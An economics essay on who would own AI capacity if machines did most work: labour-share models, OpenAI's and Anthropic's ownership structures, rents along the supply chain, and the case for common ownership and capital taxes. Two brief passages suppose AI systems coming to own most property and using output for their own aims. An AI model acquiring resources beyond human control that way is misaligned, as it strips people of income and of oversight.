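# Who would own AI productive capacity in a post-labour economy, and the case for common ownership

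## Why ownership decides incomes when machines do the work

A post-labour economy is one in which machines can do nearly all paid work, so that wages make up only a small part of total income. No country has such an economy, but economists have begun to model it because AI systems combined with robots might one day make it possible. Most households now live mainly on wages, so they would need another claim on what the machines produce, and the most common claim other than wages is ownership.

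The means of production are everything other than labour that goes into producing goods and services, such as machines, buildings, land and software. AI productive capacity is the part that produces with AI, meaning the chips, data centres, energy supply, models, robots and the firms that run them. Economists mostly call the means of production "capital", and they divide national income into a labour share, which goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. Some of the capital share is rent, which in economics means income above what was needed to bring an asset into use, for example from a monopoly or a scarce resource.

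A household's income depends on both shares and on its place in each:

$$y_i = Y\,[\,s\,l_i + (1-s)\,k_i\,]$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $s$ is the labour share, $l_i$ is the household's fraction of all wages and $k_i$ is its fraction of all capital. As $s$ shrinks towards zero, the first term disappears and the household's income approaches a fraction $k_i$ of output.

### Ten households

Suppose ten households together produce 100 a year. They all do the same amount of work for the same pay. One household owns 70% of the capital, and the other nine split the remaining 30% equally.

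| | Labour share 60 | Labour share 30 | Labour share 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, per household | 6.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Capital income, each of the nine | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| Total income, each of the nine | 7.33 | 5.33 | 3.67 |
| Total income, the large owner | 34 | 52 | 67 |

When the labour share falls from 60 to 5, each of the nine households loses half its income, although the economy produces the same amount. If every household owned a tenth of the capital, each would receive 10 in all three columns.

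The example is unfair to automation in one respect, since nobody would install machines that left output unchanged. But output would have to double, to 200, just to bring the nine back to 7.33 each, and the large owner would then receive 134. The 70% is plausible for the United States. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, reported in a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr 2026), that the richest tenth of American households hold 59% of all wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3%. Company shares, the asset closest to AI productive capacity, are much more concentrated than wealth overall.

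### Why more capital used to mean higher wages

The claim that the labour share would fall needs an argument. Machines have multiplied for centuries without causing wages to collapse, because the machines needed people.

When a rich household saves and buys more equipment, the number of workers stays the same. Each new machine has fewer workers free to use it than the one before and adds less to output, so its owner earns a lower return. Each hour of work produces more with the extra equipment, so firms bid up wages. The saver has more machines, other owners earn a little less on theirs, and everyone who works earns a little more. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, compares the owners to a few families who hold every oasis in a desert. Any one family gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is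 a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and the people who drink it benefit.

Whether capital's total income rises or falls depends on how quickly the return drops. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$: the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. For small changes it follows that

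$$\Delta \ln\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\Delta \ln\frac{K}{L}$$

where $K/L$ is capital per worker. Let capital per worker grow by 10%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the return on capital falls by about 20% relative to wages, so owners end up with about 10% less income relative to workers, despite owning more. With $\sigma = 2$, the relative return falls by only 5%, and owners gain about 5% on workers. Economists say that capital and labour are gross complements when $\sigma$ is below 1, and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

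The evidence suggests that capital and labour have been complements in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds this result very robust for the United States. They also point out that the capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, which would be a strange coincidence if capital had been able to replace labour all along. The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees with them about much else, but his *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) also puts most estimates of $\sigma$ well below 1. The title refers to the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars or heavy redistribution interrupt it. Given these estimates of $\sigma$, he was probably wrong about the centuries he studied.

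### What changes when machines can replace workers

A machine that needs no operator breaks this chain near its start. Firms can add more of these machines without bidding for workers to run them, and the return on each additional machine holds up because none sits idle for lack of an operator. Capital and labour become gross substitutes, so accumulating more capital raises its share of income.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat all work as a large collection of small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task a human can.) People can do every task, and machines can do more of them over time, starting with those that need the least computing. The tasks are complements, so the ones that still need people limit total output, and the people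 who do them earn well. Early automation therefore raises wages. Later, displaced workers crowd into the few tasks that remain, labour stops being scarce, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. This can happen while some tasks still require humans.

Automation pulls wages down, while new capital that complements the remaining human tasks pushes them up. Whether wages recover depends on which happens faster, and on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines eventually reach it, and Korinek and Suh find that wages then collapse however much people save. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. They also find that a society could keep labour scarce, even after full automation became possible, by choosing to reserve enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

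In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a milder result for wages but the same one for labour's share of income. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing (energy, food, logistics), from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which it can grow without expanding. In the model, computers eventually take over all the bottlenecks. People can still work and earn, because a person who does a job frees up the computing power a machine would have used on it, but the cost of that computing power caps the wage. Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps growing with the stock of computers. Restrepo puts a human brain at up to about $10^{18}$ operations per second, or roughly $10^{28}$ for all of humanity, against estimates of up to $10^{54}$ for the computers the economy might eventually build. If income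 follows that ratio, the labour share is practically zero, even though average wages end up higher than before AGI.

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI lowers the labour share when $\sigma$ exceeds 1, but lowers the wage only when $\sigma$ exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) likewise finds that further automation could raise average wages in the United States, but that the falling labour share would still widen inequality because so few people own much capital.

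### How far could the gap widen?

Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about an automated future. Their argument starts from the current distribution of wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. They estimate it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital, and every kind of wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

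Trammell and Patel expect worse, because poorer households own the wrong kind of wealth. About half of what the poorest half of Americans own is real estate, typically a modest family home, which contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. The gains would go to the owners of firms. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the entire bottom half owns 1%. Trammell and Patel infer from this that the Gini coefficient for share ownership is well over 0.9. Private companies, including many AI start-ups, have even fewer owners, and their share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

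That describes a high but stable inequality. Inequality keeps widening if some owners persistently save more than others or earn better returns, and historically the rich have done both. They spend a smaller part of their income, and they can pay for better advice and get into private deals closed to small savers. If one fortune grows at 7% a year and another at 5%, the ratio between them increases more than sixfold in a century and more than fortyfold in two. The savings of the rich used to limit such gaps by lowering returns and raising everyone else's wages, but this stops once capital can replace labour.

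The same reasoning applies between generations and between countries. A young person without an inheritance can now save out of wages, and a poor country can catch up by importing machines for its underused workers to operate. Both depend on labour being worth something. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality. Such a tax is an alternative to common ownership.

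### Two replies

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but argues that it doesn't follow that capital would take all of it. For labour's share to fall to zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which humans have a comparative advantage, or capital must accumulate forever, which happens only if its return always stays above what investors require. That required return includes depreciation, which is high for AI hardware because rapid progress quickly makes it obsolete. If a chip loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% net return, each new chip must earn 33% a year, however large the capital stock grows. Albrecht thinks it more natural to assume that accumulation stops at some point, with a capital share of perhaps 60 or 70%, and adds that until then a tax on capital would fall partly on wages.

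This is a good objection to the limit but a much weaker objection to the worry about ownership. The middle column of the table is roughly Albrecht's case, with a labour share of 30. If output stays the same, the nine households still lose more than a quarter of their income. Output would have to grow by about 38% to make up the loss, which is a lot easier than doubling. Whether they recover it depends on how fast output grows while the share is falling, and nobody in this exchange claims to know that.

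Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, grants in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists premises they leave unstated: humans survive and thrive alongside far more capable machines, they remain the main holders of capital, they still control their own investments, and everyone keeps respecting property rights without limit. He expects that AI systems would end up with most property if they could own it. The objection applies to every scheme of ownership, common or private, because a title to a data centre has value only if institutions enforce it.

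Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality in itself is the problem. He argues that in an economy that rich, a very small tax would support everyone in great comfort, and a person with plenty need not mind that someone else owns a galaxy. Patel disagrees, and finds such inequality hard to justify even if everyone else lives well. Mowshowitz does concede that people without capital would need transfers to survive, and that great wealth tends to turn into political power. The second point matters more for ownership, because a small tax helps only if somebody can still make the owners pay it.

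### Where things stand in late 2026

At first sight, American statistics look like the beginning of this process. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, with 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The rest includes self-employed earnings and some taxes, so it is not all capital income. A different measure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, is also at a record low. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), this second measure had stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century.

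Most of the fall in the US labour share came too early for today's AI to have caused it. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that labour's share of nonfarm business income fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, but it had already been between 54% and 57% for most of the years since 2010. Pay has not necessarily dropped, but profits have grown much faster.

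Jobs have changed less than the income figures. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence, as of July 2026, of widespread AI disruption to the labour market. Barr said much the same that month, but added that AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. In November, Barr still spoke of "relatively little displacement". That same month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on the capability of the models. If they are right, the labour share could take decades to fall far, giving a country time to build up other sources of income before it needed them.

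### Who can hold capital

Two proposals with similar names do different things here. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions, and by itself it leaves ownership where it was. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone assets, such as shares, that yield an income. UBC is one form of common ownership, which here means any arrangement in which a whole population or community holds productive assets instead of private investors. The possible holders are:

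- Private investors, who own most American AI capacity today.
- States, which can own a firm outright or hold some of its shares. This is public ownership.
- Funds, above all the sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets and spends or distributes the returns. It may acquire shares through a share levy, a tax that companies pay in their own stock, and a payout rule fixes how much it may spend each year.
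- Citizens individually, through UBC.
- Cooperatives, firms that their workers, users or suppliers own and govern, usually with one vote each.
- Commons, resources that a community uses and governs by its own rules, with no private or state owner who can exclude it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, comes close.

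## Who owns AI capacity today

Private investors own nearly all AI capacity. They range from a founder who controls a trillion-dollar company to a teacher whose pension plan holds a few of its shares. How much each kind of investor owns varies along the supply chain, from chips, data centres and power to the most capable models and the firms that use them.

Most of the capacity that would matter in a post-labour economy does not exist yet. The Congressional Research Service puts spending on AI infrastructure by large American technology companies at about $420 billion in 2025, and it cites projections of more than $1 trillion worldwide for 2026, including close to $600 billion in the United States. One investment manager expects about $7.5 trillion of new spending between 2026 and 2030. If that is roughly right, whoever finances construction over the next few years will own most of the AI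 capacity in 2030.

### Chips, data centres and power

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Broadcom and AMD design many of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, while Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory. All of these companies are publicly traded. The largest shareholders of the American ones include fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which hold the shares for pension savers and other customers. Governments own a little. Taiwan's government holds about 6% of TSMC, and the US government has taken a stake in the chip maker Intel.

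Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own or lease many of the largest data centres. All four are publicly listed, but the founders of Google and Meta hold shares with ten votes each, which lets them outvote everyone else. A saver with an index fund therefore gets part of Google's profits but practically no say in what Google does. Electricity comes from utilities, independent generators and, in many countries, state-owned companies, so public ownership is more common in electricity than in the rest of the AI supply chain.

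Ordinary savers own some AI capacity through funds that track the S&P 500, the index of large American companies that many pension plans follow. Eight companies with large AI businesses (Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta and Micron) make up more than 40% of the index's value. But the richest households own most publicly traded shares, and Trammell and Patel note that 42% of Americans held none in 2022. Having so much of the index in eight companies is also a risk for people who do own shares. The Congressional Research Service groups the AI boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, when heavy investment in a useful technology ended in a crash.

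### OpenAI's foundation

Google owns its frontier models outright. OpenAI and Anthropic, its two main American rivals, have unusual structures that limit the control of their investors.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

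Those fractions have since shrunk. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, mainly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares at that price, the buyers received about 14% of the company and the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%.

The Foundation controls the company through special rights to appoint every director and replace any of them at any time, whatever the size of its stake. Nearly the same people sit on both boards. Under the 2025 plan, six of the Foundation's eight directors would also sit on the company's board, and so would be overseeing themselves.

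At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights pay out only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the stake will pay for the nonprofit's philanthropy and gain value as the company does.

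In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. This is a poor guide to its giving, because it had held its shares for only two months. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reports that the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months. The Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that those must spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would come to more than $8 billion. It would also struggle to sell that many shares in an unlisted company.

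The public gets a large charity that has a duty to make AI benefit humanity and can dismiss the company's directors. Citizens get no shares or dividends, and no vote on who runs the Foundation or what it funds.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but its structure separates votes from profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of stock:

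| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, with minor legal exceptions | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
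| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's trustees have no financial interest in the company. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors, and that the founders' share alone can decide the other three. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit.

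Investors therefore cannot take over the board, however many shares they buy. That might matter a great deal if safety and profit conflicted. But no outsider chooses the trustees, and the trust has no claim on profits, so it has nothing to distribute. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, has money to give away. Neither structure is common ownership in the sense used here, because a population does not hold the asset in either case.

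Most of Anthropic's profits will go to ordinary investors and to other technology companies. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported selling about $93.5 billion of shares to the public at $83 each, including a small number from existing shareholders, and $26 billion privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. The two companies paid roughly $51 billion for these stakes, which were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Amazon also holds loans that it could convert into enough shares to raise its stake to 23.6%, although a cap currently stops it from converting them all.

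### Why small savers arrive late

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Six months later, small savers could buy its shares directly for the first time, at a price that implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, and many of them paid more. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at $88.91 the next day.

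Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors (individuals who buy for themselves). The offering covered only about 8% of the company, and Lichtenberg's figures imply a little over 13 billion shares in total, so even the full allocation would have given retail investors less than 2% of Anthropic.

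Trammell and Patel give several reasons why companies do so much of their growing before the public can buy shares. Investigating a firm has a fixed cost, which a fund with a billion dollars to invest can easily afford and a saver with a thousand cannot. Firms whose value lies in technology instead of equipment are harder for outsiders to judge, and publishing the details may destroy the firm's advantage. Large investors can investigate in confidence, but small ones would have to buy without that information, so they offer less and the firm has little reason to list. Trammell and Patel connect this to the growing share of American corporate capital that private firms hold. American rules have also long reserved most private share sales for "accredited" investors, roughly people with a high income or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home.

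Some households gain an early stake in AI companies through large institutions. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the state funds of Qatar and Singapore invested in Anthropic in a September 2025 funding round, and an Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI. Anyone with Amazon shares has indirectly owned a little of Anthropic for years. These routes mostly benefit people who already have a good pension or investments, or who are citizens of a state with money to invest.

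Trammell and Patel expect the barrier to grow. Companies go public to reach a larger pool of money, and if a few people owned almost everything, everyone else's savings would not be worth the trouble. For now, though, the cost of computing is pushing AI companies toward going public. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and even rich private investors can provide only so much. OpenAI seems to be reaching that limit. In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which names no source, reports that the company is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a September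 plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

### Where the rents will settle

Owning part of the chain is worth little if another part collects the rent. Suppose a business would pay up to $10 for a job that an AI model can do. Making the chips and supplying the building and electricity costs $1 per job, so each job creates $9 of value above its cost. Chip makers and cloud companies (the firms that rent out computing) charge $2 on top of the $1. Who gets the $9 depends on where competition is weak:

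| Situation | Price | Model maker | Chip makers and clouds | Owners of sites and power | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model is far ahead | $10 | $7 | $2 | $0 | $0 |
| Many models are equally good | $3 | $0 | $2 | $0 | $7 |
| Chips and clouds face competition too | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $9 |
| The same, but sites with power run short | up to $10 | $0 | $0 | up to $9 | what is left |

The model maker's $7 has to cover the cost of training the model, so only part of it is rent. Open-weight models push the market from the first row towards the second, because a business that can run a free model of nearly the same quality will pay a model maker only for the difference.

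Model makers pay cloud companies large sums. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Customers who bought through the cloud companies' marketplaces provided roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to the end of September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft has to buy chips and electricity with that revenue, so the figures do not show how much of it is rent, but they do show that the cloud companies get paid even if the model makers never earn a profit.

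Investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so they evidently expect model makers to keep a good deal of the profit as well. They could be wrong. Dina reports that OpenAI's losses are widening, and OpenAI has had trouble raising money at the price it wanted, which suggests that some investors have doubts.

Suppliers have also started to buy shares in their customers. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers to lend it money to rent that equipment, and in November bought about $1 billion of its shares. The shares protect Broadcom if profits move from chips to models. But a fall in demand for AI would hurt the same companies as suppliers, lenders and shareholders.

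The last link is the firms that use AI, which include most of the economy. If every bank adopts the same AI, competition should pass most of the savings on to customers. A firm protected from rivals by a patent, a licence or a strong brand can keep more of the savings. Some firms that use AI lose from it. The Congressional Research Service notes that automated coding has cut revenue at certain software companies, which led investors to sell their shares in 2026.

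A public fund with shares only in the leading model makers would do very well in the first row of the table and earn almost nothing in the others. A fund with shares in every layer would own a smaller piece of the winner, but it would collect something wherever listed companies kept the rent. In the last row, the rent goes to land, grid connections and power plants, and a state can capture it by owning, auctioning or taxing the sites, without buying any AI companies. In the third row, people gain as customers, so no AI fund is needed. They would still need an income, though, since cheap AI does not make land cheap, and they might be among the first to lose their jobs.

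Nobody knows which row of the table will apply, and the answer could change every few years, so a fund that a whole population depends on has good reason to spread its holdings. That reason is weaker if the fund also aims to influence how AI companies behave, because influence requires large stakes in particular firms.

### Countries without AI firms

Most of the companies named so far are American, and most of the rest are in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China has its own supply chain, which is partly state-owned. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, in which 71% got the government money first. Government investments often give the state a say in the firms' decisions. In 2026, Britain started a state venture fund for AI with £500 million (about $675 million). That November, Google spent roughly fifteen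 times as much on a single purchase of Anthropic shares.

A country that owns none of this imports its AI. If its firms replace $100 of wages with $60 of AI services from abroad, the firms or their customers gain $40. But $60 that used to go to residents now goes to foreign owners, and national income falls by that amount unless the displaced workers find other jobs. The government can tax the $40 fairly easily, but the $60 only with difficulty. If competition cuts the price of the same services to $10, only $10 leaves the country. Countries without AI firms therefore have more to gain from cheap and open models than the United States does.

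Trammell and Patel argue that once capital can replace labour, poor countries can no longer catch up by putting underused workers to work on imported machines. In the long run, they expect countries' relative incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital each had at the start. They make an exception for countries with natural resources that an automated economy needs, and point to the American data centres under construction in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states. These countries earn money from their sites and energy, but the profits on the models go to the owners abroad.

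The remaining option is to buy shares in foreign companies. Even a small country with no AI industry of its own can buy into every layer of the AI supply chain at market prices. But it needs savings, and the countries that depend most on cheap labour usually have the least to invest.

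## The arguments for common ownership, and the answers to them

A government that buys AI shares at the market price takes nothing from the sellers. Many proposals for common ownership go further and would make companies hand over shares or give the public a say in how they use their machines. Supporters argue that society helped to create AI, that the state can take part of its profits without discouraging anyone, and that ownership, unlike cash payments, lets people direct a firm.

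### Contribution

1. AI companies build mostly on knowledge, data and research that society as a whole produced.
2. Whoever helps to produce an asset deserves a share of it, in proportion to the contribution.
3. Society has not received its share.
4. Therefore society should own part of AI productive capacity.

Karl Marx wrote an early version of the first premise in notebooks from 1857 and 1858, later published as the *Grundrisse*. As industry develops, he argued, output depends less on hours of work and more on the state of science and how far firms apply it. The worker "steps to the side of the production process" and watches over the machines, which are "the power of knowledge, objectified". Marx thought capitalism would break down, because it measures wealth in labour time while constantly reducing the labour it needs. He did not conclude that society deserved a dividend. According to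 *Marx against Marx*, a close reading of the passage, its main subject is machinery, and it fits badly with the rest of his work. Socialists had usually argued that a product belongs to the workers who made it, which is a weak argument when machines do the work. In Marx's passage the producer is society as a whole, so society can claim the product instead.

Later writers turned this into a claim to income. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and a founder of AI, joined a debate on basic income in 2000. In *A Basic Income for All*, he described such an income as recognition of "shared ownership" of the resources a society produces with. Comparing rich and poor countries, he estimated that social capital, mainly stored knowledge, produces about 90% of income in a country like the United States. That could justify a flat income tax of 90%. He suggested that even 70% would pay for all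 American government programmes and leave about $8,000 a year for each inhabitant. Earners would keep 30%, three times what he guessed they had really earned. His tax would have left every company in private hands.

Alperovitz and Daly (2008), in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, base a similar claim on economic history. Output per hour of work has risen about fifteenfold since 1870, and they see no reason to think people now work harder or are cleverer. They cite the economist Robert Solow's 1957 calculation that technical change, in the broadest sense, accounted for nearly 90% of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949. They call the knowledge behind this growth an unearned gift of the past.

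Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues for funding a universal basic income through public ownership of shares. In the World Economic Forum's *A 'simple policy' to make a universal basic income a reality* (2016), he argues that companies pay taxes in return for public services, so taxes do not repay the public for its contribution to their capital. He says the public should receive shares for that contribution, like any other investor. He proposes a law that would place a percentage of the shares from every initial public offering in a "Commons Capital Depository", which would pay the dividends to everyone. In *A Tax on Robots* (2024), Varoufakis adds that AI makes the proposal more apt than ever, because users now train the machines for free. Senator Bernie Sanders also cites the public's contribution in arguing for the AI fund he proposed in 2026.

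The percentages are less useful than they look. Suppose a programmer earns $100,000 in Boston and would earn $10,000 with the same skills in a poor country. Simon's method credits society with $90,000. But the whole $100,000 would disappear without the programmer, so the same method also credits the programmer with all of it. When a product needs two things, taking away either destroys most of it, and the credits add up to far more than 100%. Solow's figure measures the growth that extra capital per worker cannot explain, but not who produced the knowledge or whether anyone paid them. Varoufakis accepts that nobody can calculate society's stake in a firm, and leaves the percentage to be decided politically.

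The second premise is weaker still, because a contributor can be owed payment without being owed ownership. The teachers who taught Nvidia's engineers contributed to Nvidia and were paid a salary. A bank that lends to a company gets interest. Shareholders own the company because they agreed to put money at risk in exchange for part of whatever was left after everyone else was paid. A government that funds research and publishes the results for anyone to use has, in effect, made a gift.

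This answer works well for teachers and for published research, but less well for the writers whose books and web pages went into training data, since many of them never agreed to any terms. Even so, the lack of payment could justify a licence fee as easily as a share. Shares are practical because nobody knows yet what the data will be worth, and granting a share doesn't require an estimate. A government can also write shares into the terms of future grants.

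It is also hard to see how the argument could support a fund for Americans alone, since people all over the world wrote the text and did the research that AI companies rely on. Simon left justice between nations aside, but remarked that rich countries can share with poor ones at low cost by exporting knowledge. Publishing an open-weight model is roughly that kind of export.

The scheme would also need to cover many companies to pay people much. At Anthropic's offer price, a 10% levy on its shares would have been worth about $110 billion. If the depository paid out 4% of that each year, every American would get about $13. A levy that applies only when a company lists its shares gives companies another reason to stay private.

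### Rent

1. Part of the income from AI is rent.
2. People would therefore make the same investments without it.
3. So the state can take it for the public without reducing useful activity.

Land is the classic case, which the American writer Henry George made famous in 1879. Nobody produces land, so a tax on its unimproved value cannot reduce the supply. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits. They expect the gains from identifying such rents to grow as labour's share of income shrinks, because capital will have to bear more of the tax burden.

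It is hard to tell rent from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten laboratories each spend $10 billion on a new kind of model. Nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $120 billion. The winner's gain of $110 billion looks like rent. But the ten together spent $100 billion to make $120 billion, a return of 20%, which may be the least investors will accept for such a gamble. If the state takes half of the winner's gain, investors as a group get back $65 billion of their $100 billion and will not invest again.

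In theory, a cash-flow tax solves this. Companies deduct all their investment at once but cannot deduct interest, and the state refunds losses at the same rate as it taxes gains. At a rate of 50%, the state takes $55 billion from the winner and pays $5 billion to each of the nine losers. It keeps $10 billion, half of the joint profit, and the gamble stays just as attractive for each dollar investors have at stake. Korinek and Lockwood warn that equal treatment of losses is hard to put into practice. A government would have to send large cheques to failing companies.

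### Owning compared with taxing

A state that shares losses in this way is already behaving like a shareholder. Let $R_t$ be a company's receipts in year $t$ and $C_t$ everything it spends, including investment. A cash-flow tax at rate $s$ with full refunds brings the state $s(R_t - C_t)$ each year, and in bad years the state pays. An investor with a non-voting stake of $s$, who supplies a fraction $s$ of the money whenever the company needs more, receives exactly the same. If investors require a return of $r$, either claim is worth

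$$V = s\sum_t \frac{R_t - C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

If the company earns only the required return, the state gains nothing under either instrument, so both collect only rent. In the example, a state that owned half of every laboratory would put in $50 billion and get back $60 billion, gaining the same $10 billion as before.

A share levy breaks this equivalence, because the state gets its shares without having paid a matching part of the past costs. For past investment, the levy is a one-off tax on existing capital. Ordinary corporate tax is only a rough version of the cash-flow tax. The American federal rate is 21%, so the federal government already has something like a non-voting 21% stake in every American company, though it does not fully share the losses and companies can move some of their profits abroad.

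If owning shares and taxing profits bring in the same cash, the case for ownership rests on the other advantages of shares. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that shareholders receive dividends wherever a company does business or moves. A state can also buy shares in foreign companies that it has no power to tax. Voting shares let a government help choose directors and approve mergers, and it might use that influence to press an AI company on safety, prices or access. The votes give it little influence if its stake is small or the founders hold a majority. Owning shares gives a government a financial interest in going easy on the company, as critics sometimes object, but a profits tax at a rate equal to its stake gives it the same interest.

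Korinek and Lockwood also ask which taxes would still work. In their model, the most that a government can raise by taxing wages, as a fraction of output, is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the capital share and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people reduce their hours when take-home pay falls. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a labour share of 60% allows at most 46% of output. A labour share of 30% allows 26%, about what all American taxes raise today, but the tax on wages would have to be 87%. A labour share of 5% allows less than 5%.

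Korinek and Lockwood would therefore turn first to taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax at rate $\tau$ has the same effect as a tax of $\tau/(1+\tau)$ on wages and existing wealth. A rate of 25% works like a 20% levy on existing wealth, which owners pay as they spend it, and the tax does not discourage saving.

This fails if AI systems come to own most capital and use the output for aims of their own, because then little of it becomes human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood treat that case like harvesting a forest. Each year the government takes a fraction $\tau$ of the capital for people and lets the rest grow. If people value next year's wellbeing at $\beta$ times this year's, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the best $\tau$ maximises

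$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\,[\ln\tau + t\ln(1-\tau)]$$

A higher $\tau$ lets people consume more now but leaves less capital for later years. The best balance is $\tau = 1-\beta$, or about 4% a year. The rate rises to about 11% if people care more about steady consumption and the capital could grow by 20% a year. By the same calculation, a publicly owned AI should distribute about 4% of its resources a year and reinvest the rest. In both cases, Korinek and Lockwood assume that a human government could still collect the tax or the payout.

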